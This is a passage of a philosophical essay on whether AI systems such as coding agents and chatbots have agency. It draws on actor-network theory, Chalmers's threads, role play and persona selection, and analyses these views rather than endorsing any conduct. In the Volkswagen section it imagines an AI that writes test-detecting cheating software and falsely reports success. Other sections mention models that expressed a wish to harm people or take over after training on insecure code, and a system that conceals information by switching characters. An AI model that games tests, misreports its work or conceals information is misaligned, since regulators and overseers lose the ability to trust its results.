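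In the original version of Pereboom's first case, the scientists controlled Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. Some critics objected that Plum was no longer an agent, because the scientists did the deciding. Pereboom rewrote the case so that the scientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish, but Plum still reasons and decides for himself. Pereboom would not have needed this change if control made no difference to agency. The story of Ernie needed no such revision, although Diana arranged far more about him than the scientists did about Plum.

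### Origin, revision and control

The claim that an artefact's goals are not its own can therefore mean that they originated with people, that the artefact cannot revise them, or that other people control what it does with them. Common cases differ in all these respects:

| Case | Where do its final goals come from? | Can it revise them? | Does someone else control what it does now? |
|---|---|---|---|
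| Thermostat | The maker and the householder | No | Yes, by choosing the temperature |
| Dog chasing a rabbit | Evolution | Hardly | No |
| AlphaZero during a game | Its programmers | No | No |
| Coding agent during a repair | The company and the programmer | It can drop a step; unclear whether it can drop the goal | Only if someone steps in |
| Plum under remote control | Partly the scientists | He has the ability, but they influence its use | Yes |
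| Ernie | Diana | Yes | No |

The fact that an artefact's goals came from people does not show that it has no agency of its own. Everyone's first goals come from somewhere else. As List argues, even free will cannot require control over one's whole causal history, and courts do not require such control either. A judge who holds someone responsible for breaking a contract asks whether the person was a competent adult in control of their actions, not whether they created their own character.

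Chai and Railton write that people still specify most of the goals of current AI systems, as a passenger chooses the destination of a driverless car or an engineer gives a coding agent its task. The systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Chai and Railton think agency can involve more than this, because people and other natural agents also form and modify their end goals. They say this ability is useful because an agent with many fixed responses is less able to adapt when circumstances change, although such responses need less thought and work well in recurring situations.

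If they are right, current artefacts lack much of the autonomy, or independence in choosing goals, that people have, but they may still have agency. The dog acts when it chases a rabbit, even though it cannot decide to stop caring about rabbits. Being unwilling to revise a goal is also different from being unable to. List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said of his stand against the Church that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up values he was not prepared to give up.

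People also judge assigned goals by their other goals. A taxi driver gets her destination from a passenger, but she takes the fare because she wants the money, and she will refuse to drive through a flood. The coding agent may have no other goals by which to judge the repair. This is a real difference, but the trip is more fully the driver's own because it fits with the rest of what she wants, and an artefact could in principle have such further goals, whatever their source. Chai and Railton mention that children as young as three or four start to resist adult requests they consider harmful or unfair. Some models also refuse harmful requests. Their makers trained them to refuse, but parents teach children about fairness too. It is harder to establish whether a refusal depends on a stable concern that also shapes what the model does elsewhere.

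The argument is strongest when people continue to control the artefact. If someone else controls everything an artefact does, as a puppeteer controls a puppet, the agency belongs to that person. A drone whose pilot steers every turn is close to this. But the amount of control varies, and it is often much smaller than the term "human control" implies. The programmer chose which bug the coding agent worked on but had no influence on which file it would change.

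She and the company could both have stopped it, but having the power to intervene is different from controlling what happens. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a case in which Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones acted on his own, even though Black could have ensured the result. In the same way, an off switch that nobody presses does not make the edit to the settings file someone else's act.

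A system that only needs a prompt to start also depends less on people than one they control continuously. List suggests that a system may be an agent only while it is working, as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant until spring. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. A single instruction starts the drone but determines very little of what it does.

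More than one party may try to control the coding agent, and their aims can conflict. The company's standing instructions may forbid an edit that the programmer asks for, and training may have left the model with a tendency that neither of them wants. If the agent refuses the edit, the programmer does not control what it does, and the company controls it only as far as its general rule covers the case. If the agent makes the edit, the company does not control it. Anyone who claims that the agent's agency belongs only to these people would have to say whose it is in each case.

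## Agency delegated to artefacts or shared with them

If neither the programmer nor the company fully controls the coding agent, its agency may not belong to any one party. Many sociologists and information-systems researchers think agency lies in arrangements of people and things. On this view, an answer to "Who changed the settings file?" is incomplete if it names only the programmer, only the company or only the software.

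Kuss and Meske (2025), in *From Entity to Relation?*, reviewed 295 journal articles and found three main conceptions of agency. Inherent agency belongs to a thing because of what it is, as when enactivists trace agency to an organism's self-production. Behavioural agency depends on what a thing does, as in formal measures of goal pursuit. Relational agency emerges from interactions among people and technical systems. Kuss and Meske think the relational conception could solve problems that the other two face, but that researchers who study AI seldom use it because it requires a complicated picture of what exists.

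### Latour's speed bump

A council that wants drivers to slow down outside a school can post a police officer there or build a speed bump. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that the bump has agency as much as a person does. His reason, as Spinuzzi (2006) explains in *Reading :: Acting with Technology*, was that the bump takes over the officer's responsibilities and often carries them out more faithfully.

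Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded actor-network theory in the 1980s. They held that researchers should describe people, machines and natural things in the same terms. Under Latour's test, which Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) quote in *AI, agency and responsibility*, a thing is an actor if it makes a difference to the course of some other agent's action and some trial can detect that difference. The council could test the speed bump by removing it and measuring the traffic. If drivers then go faster, the bump was an actor.

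Fritz, Brandt and colleagues describe some of Latour's other examples in *Moral agency without responsibility?*. A hotel attaches clumsy weights to its keys, so guests hand the keys in at the desk before they go out. Latour also thought that in a fatal shooting, neither the shooter nor the gun does the killing alone, because "action is a property of associated entities".

*Material Agency* traces this kind of view to an "argument by parity". The argument is that if a person and a technology are so well coordinated that together they constitute an activity, there seems to be no principled reason to credit only the person with it. But two things can both be necessary for a result and still contribute in different ways, as when a baker uses an oven and only the baker is trying to make bread.

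In the invoice case, both the coding agent and the settings file it edited pass Latour's test. The programmer's day went differently with the agent than it would have without it, and the file's old date format changed the course of the repair. The theory therefore loses the distinction between the agent and the file. List's counterfactual conditions keep it, because they require that a goal of the system's own make a difference to what the system does. An engineer can at least look for such a goal in the coding agent, whereas a list of settings has no part that could hold one.

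Actor-network theorists can reply that they never credited speed bumps with intentions. Fritz and colleagues quote the sociologist Matthias Wieser, who understands the agency of things as their power and their resistance to what people want. On this reading, the theory is a useful rule for researchers, who would otherwise overlook keys and door-closers. It also does not compete with the other accounts of agency, because almost anyone can agree that speed bumps have power over drivers.

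Fritz and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and want to reserve the word "agency" for people. They point out that when a woman opens a window, we explain it by her purpose, such as airing the room, but when a gust blows it open, we explain it by earlier events. This difference is real, and actor-network theory obscures it. But it is a difference between two kinds of explanation, and it does not guarantee that only human behaviour should be explained by purpose. A dog that pushes a door open to reach its dinner, for example, also has a purpose.

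### Conditional, delegated and need-based agency

Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi answered Latour by dividing agency into kinds. They work in activity theory, which studies what people do as purposeful activity carried out with tools. In *Some Thoughts on Agency*, Nardi defines conditional agency as the power to produce effects, including unintended ones. A thing has delegated agency if it carries out intentions delegated to it by somebody or something else. Need-based agency belongs to beings that have needs and act to meet them. Nardi contrasts a volcano, whose lava flows without regard for what lies in its path, with a plant that reaches for the sun and attracts the particular bees it depends on.

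Applied to four cases, the scheme that Spinuzzi reports from their 2006 book gives these results:

| | Conditional | Delegated | Need-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | Yes | No | No |
| Speed bump | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sheepdog | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it has biological needs but no cultural ones |
| Police officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this view, Latour noticed that the speed bump and the officer both have delegated agency, but wrongly concluded that they have the same agency. Spinuzzi calls the scheme brilliant but says he is still thinking it through. He also mentions that activity theory itself awkwardly suggests a kind of symmetry between people and things, because its founders taught that people's activities exist only through the tools and practices they use.

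Alan Rudy raised a different difficulty in a comment on Spinuzzi's review. Kaptelinin and Nardi count a Mars probe as producing effects according to an intention, although the intention is not the probe's. If that is enough for delegated agency, natural things can have it too. A stream that turns a miller's wheel realises the miller's intention, even though nobody designed the stream.

The sheepdog is the more relevant example for artefacts. It gathers the flock because the shepherd whistles, so its agency is delegated, but it is also plainly acting. Delegated agency therefore doesn't exclude agency of one's own. Kaptelinin and Nardi deny that artefacts have needs, but would have to argue for that separately. Nardi grants something like need-based agency to social entities such as firms, which have no biological needs, so she has to explain why a program could not have it too.

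The edit to the settings file is also hard to classify. Nobody intended it, so it counts as conditional agency, like the path of the lava. But it was a step towards a result the programmer had asked for, so it also looks delegated. The scheme has no category for means that the delegate chose, and much of the dispute about language-model agents is about such means.

### Carrying out other people's intentions

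Wong quotes a definition of digital agency from Ågerfalk's *Artificial intelligence as digital agency* (2020) that combines delegation with operating on one's own. A thermostat's controller seems to meet both conditions, since it works unattended on the householder's behalf. Anyone who wants a stricter definition has to explain further what operating on one's own involves, which leads back to learning, goals and beliefs.

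In *Computer systems: moral entities but not moral agents* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems, unlike rocks, have intentionality, though it is derived from people. Designers build the systems to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users supply those inputs for their own purposes. An alarm that rings at seven reflects the manufacturer's intention that it ring at the set time and the sleeper's intention to get up. Johnson denied that computer systems are moral agents, because they have no mental states and so never intend anything themselves.

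Johnson's view fits the alarm clock well. It is harder to say what intention the edit to the settings file carried, since nobody had that edit in mind. Johnson could say that the engineers intended the system to make whatever edits a task required, and that the programmer intended it to do whatever would fix the bug. Both claims are plausible, but such general intentions leave the particulars open. If an editor tells a translator to make a poem work in English, the translator still chooses the rhymes, even though that choice serves the editor's wish.

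### The Volkswagen emissions software

Johnson and Verdicchio developed this view into an account of three kinds of agency. Causal agency is the power to bring things about, which people and artefacts both have. Intentional agency also requires intentions, which they take to be mental states that only people have. Triadic agency belongs to a user, a designer and an artefact together. They use "user" to mean whoever commissions an artefact to achieve a goal, even if someone else operates it.

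Their example is the fraud that the US Environmental Protection Agency uncovered at Volkswagen in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars used sensors to detect when someone was testing a car. During a test, the software adjusted the catalytic converters and valves to reduce emissions. In ordinary driving it turned this equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose as high as 40 times the legal limit.

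The managers were the users in this triad, and they wanted a car that performed to a certain level and met the agency's standards. The engineers were the designers. According to the managers, the engineers realised that the engines could not meet the standards without heavy investment, did not want to tell their superiors, and added the software on their own initiative. The software was the artefact. It had no intentions, but the plan to cheat would have failed without it, and Johnson and Verdicchio add that it helped to shape the engineers' intentions. Nobody can plan to behave well only during tests without some way to recognise a test. The fraud needed all three, and Johnson and Verdicchio count them all as part of the agency that produced it.

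They then imagine a future Volkswagen where an AI has replaced the engineers who design software. The managers tell it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, but regulators later find that it has written much the same cheating software as the engineers did. Coding agents have since made this scenario much less futuristic than it was in 2018. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the AI takes the designer's place in the triad but has only causal agency. To find out who is responsible, they look at an earlier triad, in which managers commissioned the AI and human engineers built it. They ask whether those people considered that the AI might find an illegal solution.

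The two versions of the story have the same structure. In the first, the managers delegated a goal to the engineers, who found a means that the managers may not have known about. Johnson and Verdicchio still attribute intentional agency to the engineers, and the managers tried to blame them. In the second, the AI receives a similar goal in the same way and arrives at the same means. If it lacks intentional agency, this can't be because someone delegated the task to it.

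Their reason is that the AI is software. They write that "AI is computational, whereas intentions are not", though they concede that they have no decisive evidence against the view that a computation could be a mental state. They therefore assume that computers lack intentions, and their triadic account does not establish it. A reader who thinks that some artefacts do have intentions could accept the triad and put a second or third intentional agent in it.

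Experiments would be a better guide than the triad to whether the imagined AI had a goal, and they would work the same way whoever gave it the task. Suppose the regulators announced that they would measure emissions on the open road. The cheating software would carry on as before, because it only responds to signs of a laboratory test. An AI designer that had the goal of passing should abandon the trick and try something else, perhaps a cleaner engine or a way to recognise the regulators' route. If it kept producing the old software, it would look more like the software it designed than the engineers it replaced.

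Johnson and Verdicchio also consider an extreme case, in which one superintelligent system fills all three places by setting the goal, designing the solution and carrying it out. They reply that people must at some point have decided to build such a technology and delegate to it, and that investigators can trace responsibility back to those people. They want to keep responsibility with people because this encourages people to take care. This is a sensible policy for deciding whom to hold to account, but it doesn't settle what the system itself is doing.

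### Supervisors, options and social roles

The philosopher Sven Nyholm was more willing than Johnson to credit the artefact with agency of its own. In 2018 he argued that self-driving cars and military robots can pursue goals within a limited domain, follow rules as they do so, and remain under the authority of someone who can stop them or take over. He called this supervised and deferential agency. In his view, a trip in a self-driving car is a collaboration in which the human chooses the destination and is in charge, while the car drives.

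Someone who is supervised can still be an agent. A young girl painting a fence with her father is still painting, even though he chooses the fence, watches her work and takes the brush when the paint starts to drip. Nyholm's position is more consistent on this point than the view that a supervised machine must be a tool. But the comparison with the car works only if the car pursues a goal, as the child obviously does. To establish that, Nyholm needs one of the definitions of goal pursuit, and those definitions disagree.

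In *Artefacts Without Agency* (2009), Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers tried to account for the influence of artefacts without giving them any agency. They proposed that artefacts change people's "action schemes". An action scheme is the set of actions open to someone in a situation, together with how attractive each of them is. A speed bump leaves drivers free to pass the school at full speed but makes this much less attractive. The Volkswagen software added a new option, to sell a dirty car that passed a clean-air test. Designers are responsible for the options they create, while drivers and managers are responsible for the ones they choose.

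This account explains nearly everything Latour wanted to explain about speed bumps and hotel keys, without blurring the distinction between causing and acting. It also covers some uses of AI. In *The concept of agency in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Dattathrani and De’ (2022) studied a technician who used an AI system to screen patients for early-stage breast cancer. They concluded that AI influences such work more than traditional technology does, and took this as a reason to distinguish its agency from that of older systems. Illies and Meijers could describe the same influence as a change in what the technician can do and in how hard it is for her to disagree with the machine.

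Their proposal is about how artefacts alter human choices, so it is less helpful for explaining what happens between one human choice and the next. The coding agent gave the programmer a new option, to have a bug fixed without reading the code, and she took it. Several steps later, the agent made an edit to the settings file that she had neither considered nor chosen.

Chatbots hold conversations and take on roles in people's lives, so their influence is partly social. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that some AI systems are social agents because they respond to social norms and institutions and act in ways that change relationships between people. One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie that she marketed as a "virtual girlfriend". In May 2023 it had about 1,000 customers, who paid a dollar a minute. Another example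 is a planned Google system that would attend meetings for people who could not be there, deliver their main points and take notes. Symons and Abumusab suggest that meetings as we know them would cease to exist if everybody sent one.

Symons and Abumusab reject what they call the threshold model, in which sharp criteria divide agents from everything else. They prefer to study dimensions and degrees of agency, without assuming that agency must look like an adult human's. They also distrust common sense, because companies have an incentive to build products that trick people into seeing a person.

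On one account, social agents intervene in social life and respond to norms. The first criterion is easier to meet. A speed bump changes how drivers and pedestrians interact, and a new motorway can destroy a village, but responding to norms requires more. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her family considers it rude to address an elder by first name. A system that merely reproduced the most common polite phrases would go on using first names. If the chatbot instead changed its forms of address, and changed them again when the conversation turned to a family with other customs, it would be responding to a norm in at least a minimal sense. This would be evidence about the chatbot itself, even though the norm is social.

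### When the machine finishes the sentence

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents but think they change human agency in a new way. People have long extended their thinking into notebooks and keyboards. Similarly, a potter forms her idea of the pot as she works, in response to how the clay behaves. But in these cases the person is by far the most complex part of the system, and the tool is passive.

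A language model that completes text as a writer types takes an active part in the writing. It uses what she has written, along with her earlier documents, to offer the next words before she has settled on them. Barandiaran and Almendros describe two loops in ordinary writing. In one, the writer produces text, which prompts her to write more. In the other, she rereads the text and sometimes decides that it is not quite what she meant. With automatic completion, the model joins the first loop, and she may accept as her own a sentence she never wrote. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in her and partly in the exchange with the machine.

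The idea captures something that "tool" and "assistant" both miss, because a tool makes no suggestions and an assistant's suggestions come across as somebody else's. How far the writer still acts probably depends on the second loop. If she would have noticed and deleted a sentence had it misrepresented her, then leaving it in is her own act. If she accepts whatever appears, her role comes closer to just pressing "send".

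The coding agent in the invoice case is a poor example of midtended agency, because the programmer asked for a repair and came back a few minutes later. A programmer who accepts one suggested line at a time is a better example, because they interact with the model throughout. The two tools may even run on the same model, so whether agency is blended in this way depends on how people use an artefact and not just on what it is. This supports relational accounts, at least as accounts of *human* agency.

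### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think that most of these proposals share a mistake. Researchers treat agency as a property that individuals have in varying amounts, then claim that AI systems have more and more of it. Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status that people attribute to one another in social situations, and that it goes together with holding someone accountable. They make the same criticism of Symons and Abumusab, who divide agency into several dimensions but still treat it as a property of the individual system. They object to actor-network theory because it attributes agency to things without examining who benefits, which can draw attention away from the people with power.

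Anthropologists draw some of their evidence from grammar, which can show whom speakers treat as the source of an event. In Samoan, for example, grammar can mark the difference between a boy who throws a rock and a boy who falls. Anthropologists also cite a study in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent after talking to it, while others did not. *Technical Agency in Practice* reports similar variation in three video recordings, where people treated a technology as a conversation partner, as an active part of what they were doing or as an opponent.

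Timaite and Castelle suspect that the industry benefits from talking about agents, because if the public believes that a system acts by itself, its makers can pass on the blame when it does harm. Hipólito (2026) makes the same accusation more sharply, arguing that the label "Agentic AI" hides the people and institutions who design, prompt and deploy these systems, and that agency lies in the choices these people and institutions make.

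They may well be right about the incentive, but a belief can be convenient and still be true. A company can also be to blame for what its agents do, as employers often are for what their staff do. Johnson and Verdicchio's triad already spreads agency across people and machines while keeping all the responsibility with people.

A more basic problem with the claim that agency *is* an attribution is that attributions can be wrong. Doctors sometimes mistake a conscious but almost completely paralysed patient for an unconscious one. She may try to signal with her eyes for weeks before anyone notices, and she is acting during that time even though no one attributes agency to her. Conversely, a volcano's eruption does not become an action because villagers blame it on the volcano's temper. Barandiaran and Almendros reject "social relationism" about artefacts for much the same reason, and insist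 that people examine how a system works before settling on a convention about it.

Timaite and Castelle could answer that the doctors' mistake shows up only because other people later correct it, through a practice of attribution with better evidence. That seems true, but the better evidence is about the patient. The doctors change their minds because they learn that her eye movements answer their questions. Timaite and Castelle are right that how people come to treat machines as agents is an empirical subject of its own, and it is worth studying, but this replaces the question of whether the machines act with the question of who thinks they do.

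### Delegates who act

Employees and solicitors act even when they carry out other people's wishes. The sociologist Rammert (2008) notes in *Where the action is* that people commonly divide an action between a principal, for whom someone acts, and an agent, who performs it. So working on someone's behalf does not show that an artefact lacks agency.

Delegating a task to an artefact does not show that the artefact has agency. A council can delegate traffic control to a police officer or to a speed bump. Both then stand in the same relation to the council, but they handle the task differently. The officer waves through an ambulance with its siren on because she knows what the rule is for, whereas the bump slows it like any other vehicle. A coding agent falls somewhere between the two, and engineers can find out where by giving it tasks in which following an instruction to the letter would defeat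 the instruction's purpose.

Rammert also asks why a combination of people and machines should not count as a collective actor, like an organisation. Perhaps it should, and List's argument that a firm can act on a judgement none of its directors holds offers some support. But a collective can act even if some of its parts do not, so we cannot infer that a machine acts from its being part of one. An orchestra's performance of a symphony belongs to the orchestra and requires both violinists and violins, but only the violinists are acting.

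## Whether the agent is the model, the character or the whole system

The parts of a coding agent are hard to tell apart. When the programmer says "it changed my settings", "it" could mean a file of parameters, the computation that produced one command, the helpful character who reported that the bug was fixed, or everything the company set running when she made her request. A dog doesn't raise this problem because its brain, body and temperament stay together, whereas engineers can replace one part of a language-model agent and keep the rest.

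### The candidates

The trained model is a long list of numbers, and a company may use copies of it for thousands of customers at once. A running instance is one copy at work on particular hardware. The persona is the character the outputs express. The whole system consists of the model, its instructions, the record of the task, any saved notes and the tool loop that carries out commands. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours another candidate, which he calls a thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of a single conversation.

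| Candidate | How long does it last? | Does it have the goal of repairing the program? | What does it contribute to the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Until the company withdraws it | No, only a disposition to take up such tasks | The dispositions behind every output |
| Running instance | Perhaps a single output | Only while it processes text that states the goal | The words of the command |
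| Character | As long as the outputs keep to it | Yes, if characters can have goals | A role that the command has to fit |
| Thread | For the task, or longer with saved notes | Yes, if the recorded request guides the outputs | The series of outputs that led to the command |
| Whole system | As long as the company runs it | Yes, on the same condition | The command and its execution |

Suppose engineers pause the coding agent just before it edits the settings file. If they load a different but equally capable model and give it the same record, it will probably make much the same edit, because the record contains the request, the failed test and the old date format. If they keep the model and erase the record, the repair stops. Adding an instruction to write like a pirate will change the final message but probably not the edit. By List's test, which is based on what made the difference to an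 action, the recorded goal matters a great deal, and much more than which capable model is running or how the character talks.

The goal seems to belong to the record together with some model that can act on it. The record can guide a model without having a goal itself, just as a shopping list can guide whoever carries it. This favours the view that the agent is the thread or the whole system.

### One conversation in many places

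The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a chatbot lasts long enough to be the companion that users seem to meet. Keeling and Street (2026) quote his argument in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Ten steps of a conversation might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, and many large models also route different inputs through different sub-networks. Only the written record connects one step to the next, and that is not enough to make a single companion, just as a patient's notes do not make two successive doctors one person.

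*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates Chalmers's view with an Amazon shopping cart. The cart runs on several machines around the world, yet customers can put things in it and find them there later, so it is a real and lasting virtual object. The example shows that something can persist on scattered hardware, but not that what persists is an agent, since a shopping cart isn't one.

Keeling and Street answer the point about doctors by saying that two copies of a model, unlike two doctors, have the same dispositions. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included, she would presumably continue the first doctor's mental life. They concede that this reply fails when a service sends harder questions to a larger model. They also appeal to Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of connections, such as remembering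 an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention. The coding agent's record supports connections of roughly this kind, for instance when a plan in one output leads to an edit several outputs later.

Birch's argument is about persistence, and agency may need less persistence than friendship does. He allows that a model could in principle have momentary mental states. If two doctors treat a patient in turn, somebody is acting throughout. A critic could still say that a series of agents carried out the repair and that no single one pursued it from start to finish, but this would concede that there were agents.

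Chalmers calls threads "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix for systems whose behaviour people can interpret as a believer's, whether or not the systems believe anything. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience, and so avoids the interesting problem. The omission matters less for agency, unless action requires experience. But a quasi-agent may or may not be an agent, so Chalmers identifies threads as candidates without settling whether they act.

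### Role play

A pre-trained model can continue a sermon or a fraudulent letter equally well. In 2022 a writer known as Janus described such models as simulators and the characters in their outputs as simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can use words like "belief" and "goal" without taking the software for a human being. They liken it more to an improviser than to an actor with a script, because it does not settle on one character in advance. The model maintains a probability distribution over the many characters compatible with the text so far, and this distribution changes as the conversation goes on.

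On this account, the coding agent's goal resembles Hamlet's wish to avenge his father. The actor doesn't have that wish, Hamlet doesn't exist, and nobody is killed when Hamlet stabs Polonius. This gives the illusory answer a precise meaning in the invoice case. The model produces the words of a helpful programmer who wants the tests to pass, but the model has no such desire and the programmer is fictional. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a similar view of chatbots' outputs, which he treats as literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. People can still learn from them, much as they learn from scientific instruments.

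An actor who plays Hamlet is himself an agent, who crosses the stage and decides how long to pause. If a model were like him, it would have its own goal of portraying the character, and the comparison would only move the agency from the character to the model. An argument from role play to the absence of any agency must therefore treat the model as only a simulator, a process that produces Hamlet's lines with nobody performing them. "Role play" is then a figure of speech, since pretending requires an intention to pretend.

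The coding agent also differs from a play because its edit changes a real file. Suppose a restaurant hires a man to play the part of a waiter, and he takes real orders and brings real food. His cheerfulness may be an act, but he is waiting tables. The volcano shows that real effects are not enough for action, but the waiter's part also guides how he responds to orders. If the role of helpful programmer guides the coding agent's commands in the same way, even when a step fails, then its goal passes the tests that engineers would apply to any other goal. A sceptic can fairly reply that the man, like the taxi driver, is an agent because of his other aims. But the objection is then that the coding agent lacks further goals, and no longer that its goal is fictional.

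### How training selects a character

Companies deliberately choose which character a model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe the process in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). Pre-training produces a model that can simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers compare the Assistant to a character in a story that the model generates. They think people can sensibly attribute beliefs and goals to the character, even if people should hesitate to attribute them to the model.

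In a strict version of this idea, every training example is evidence about who is speaking. If c is a possible character and y is the output in the example, then

P(c | y) ∝ P(y | c) · P(c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a weight of 90% to a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Engineers then train it on code with a security hole that nobody requested. The careful programmer would write such code with probability 0.01, the careless one with 0.3 and the malicious one with 0.9. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.009, 0.027 and 0.009, which rescale to new weights of 20%, 60% and 20%. Training on examples that contained only code has raised the malicious programmer's weight from 1% to 20%.

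Betley and colleagues found something like this in experiments that Marks and colleagues cite. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, but not when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The formula gives the same result, because all three programmers would comply with such a request, so their weights would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, since some internal features appear only after the later training.

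Researchers have also found internal states that correspond to the character. Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists after pre-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Shifting the activations away from the Assistant's end made models respond as if they were no longer AI assistants. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control character traits. These interventions show that such states affect what the system does, so the character, whatever its ultimate status, is more than something readers project onto the text.

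### Is anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency". By agency they roughly mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred states. On one extreme view, the model itself is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People in the field call this agent a shoggoth, after a monster from horror fiction. On the opposite view, the model runs the simulation as an operating system or the laws of physics would, and has no preferences, so any agency is the Assistant's.

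An intermediate possibility is that the model contains a simple mechanism that chooses which character to express. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A company trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to answer as Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics and as Alice otherwise. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, yet the system as a whole conceals information it could have given. The arrangement of the parts explains this, as it does for List's firm, whose judgement none of its directors shares.

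Some evidence counts against there being another agent behind the Assistant character. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting of a conversation, it continued them as though they came from a data file, adding lines of technical metadata instead of a poem. Another model, told to repeat a word many times, eventually drifted into text resembling its training documents. An actor who drops a role still has goals of his own, but these models had no apparent goals once they dropped the Assistant character.

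A coin-flip experiment complicates the question of whether the agent is the model or the character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless sum about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the harmless task appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads with tails. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

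The Assistant's preferences thus affected text not written in the Assistant's voice. Perhaps the model had acquired those preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's traits had carried over into everything the model produced. Marks and colleagues say that their observations do not settle which explanation is right. The experiment does show that a preference can persist when the speaker changes. The comparison with Hamlet would not suggest this, since we don't expect an actor to share Hamlet's tastes offstage.

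### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street argue that the character plausibly has a mind if Dennett is right about minds, though they don't claim to have shown that he is. They think people are wrong to look for this mind inside the model, because it emerges in the conversation as user and model each predict what the other will do. They rely on Dennett's test of successful prediction, and on his further idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of something than a complete list of its physical details.

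They test the idea on a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a long-winded bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move equally well from her desire to keep order at court or from what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen should behave. The second explanation needs only the two players' minds instead of four, and it still works when Roberta steps out of character, so the queen has no mind of her own.

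A chatbot's character would likewise not count as having a mind if the model had a mind that explained the character's behaviour better. Keeling and Street think the model doesn't, partly because of results like the poem about cats. The user can't be supplying the mind either, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does for his volleyball, Wilson. Two castaways who tried to predict Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball does could show either of them to be wrong. A chatbot's character refuses some requests and grants others, so two users can check their predictions against the same answers and revise them in the same direction.

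This is a good reply to the claim that users merely imagine the character. But on this view the character has a mind only because the model lacks one. Evidence that models have preferences of their own, which the coin-flip experiment provides on one reading, would therefore have the odd effect of making the character less of an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros also find something "ghostly" in the exchange between person and machine, and grant that it produces genuine conversations. But they call the language model a "library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent. Both pairs of writers locate the apparent speaker in the interaction, but they disagree about whether predictive success is enough for a mind.

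### How stable are characters?

A character that changed with every conversation would be a poor candidate for an agent with goals. Anthropic mentions that, for a brief period, xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations could move models away from the Assistant persona.

The largest study of declared personas is *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers a month of activity by 148,335 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 22% of the agents had a profile description long enough to analyse. The researchers used a language model to convert these descriptions and the agents' posts into vectors, then measured how close they were in meaning. For comparison, they paired posts with other agents' descriptions at random. They counted posts as matching their own agent's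 description only if the two were closer than 95% of the random pairs.

By that standard, 11.03% of comments and 5.83% of posts matched their author's description. Random pairs match 5% of the time, so posts matched their own author's description barely more often than a stranger's. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Feng and colleagues also compared 9,214 agents before and after their most popular posts, and 71% moved further from their descriptions afterwards.

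They attribute the last result to social reward, but similarity was falling over time anyway, and they report no comparison with agents whose posts were split at an arbitrary point. Formulaic messages for trading a token may also have affected the figures, since they made up 57.2% of all posts in the data and resemble hardly anyone's description of their interests. The measure also captures topics more than goals, and a gardener can argue about politics online without giving up gardening.

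The study shows that a few lines of self-description do not produce a character that reliably pursues the interests it declares. It provides much less evidence about the character that training selects. For example, an agent whose profile describes a lover of medieval poetry might post about tokens all week and remain the same obliging Assistant.

*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, such as around the instance, the model or the persona, and reports that models generally prefer coherent identities. These preferences may help make a character stable, but a system's stated preference for an identity is weaker evidence than consistent behaviour. A better test of the coding agent would be to give it the same repair under several personas and check whether it pursued the same result when the usual edit failed.

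### What follows for the three answers

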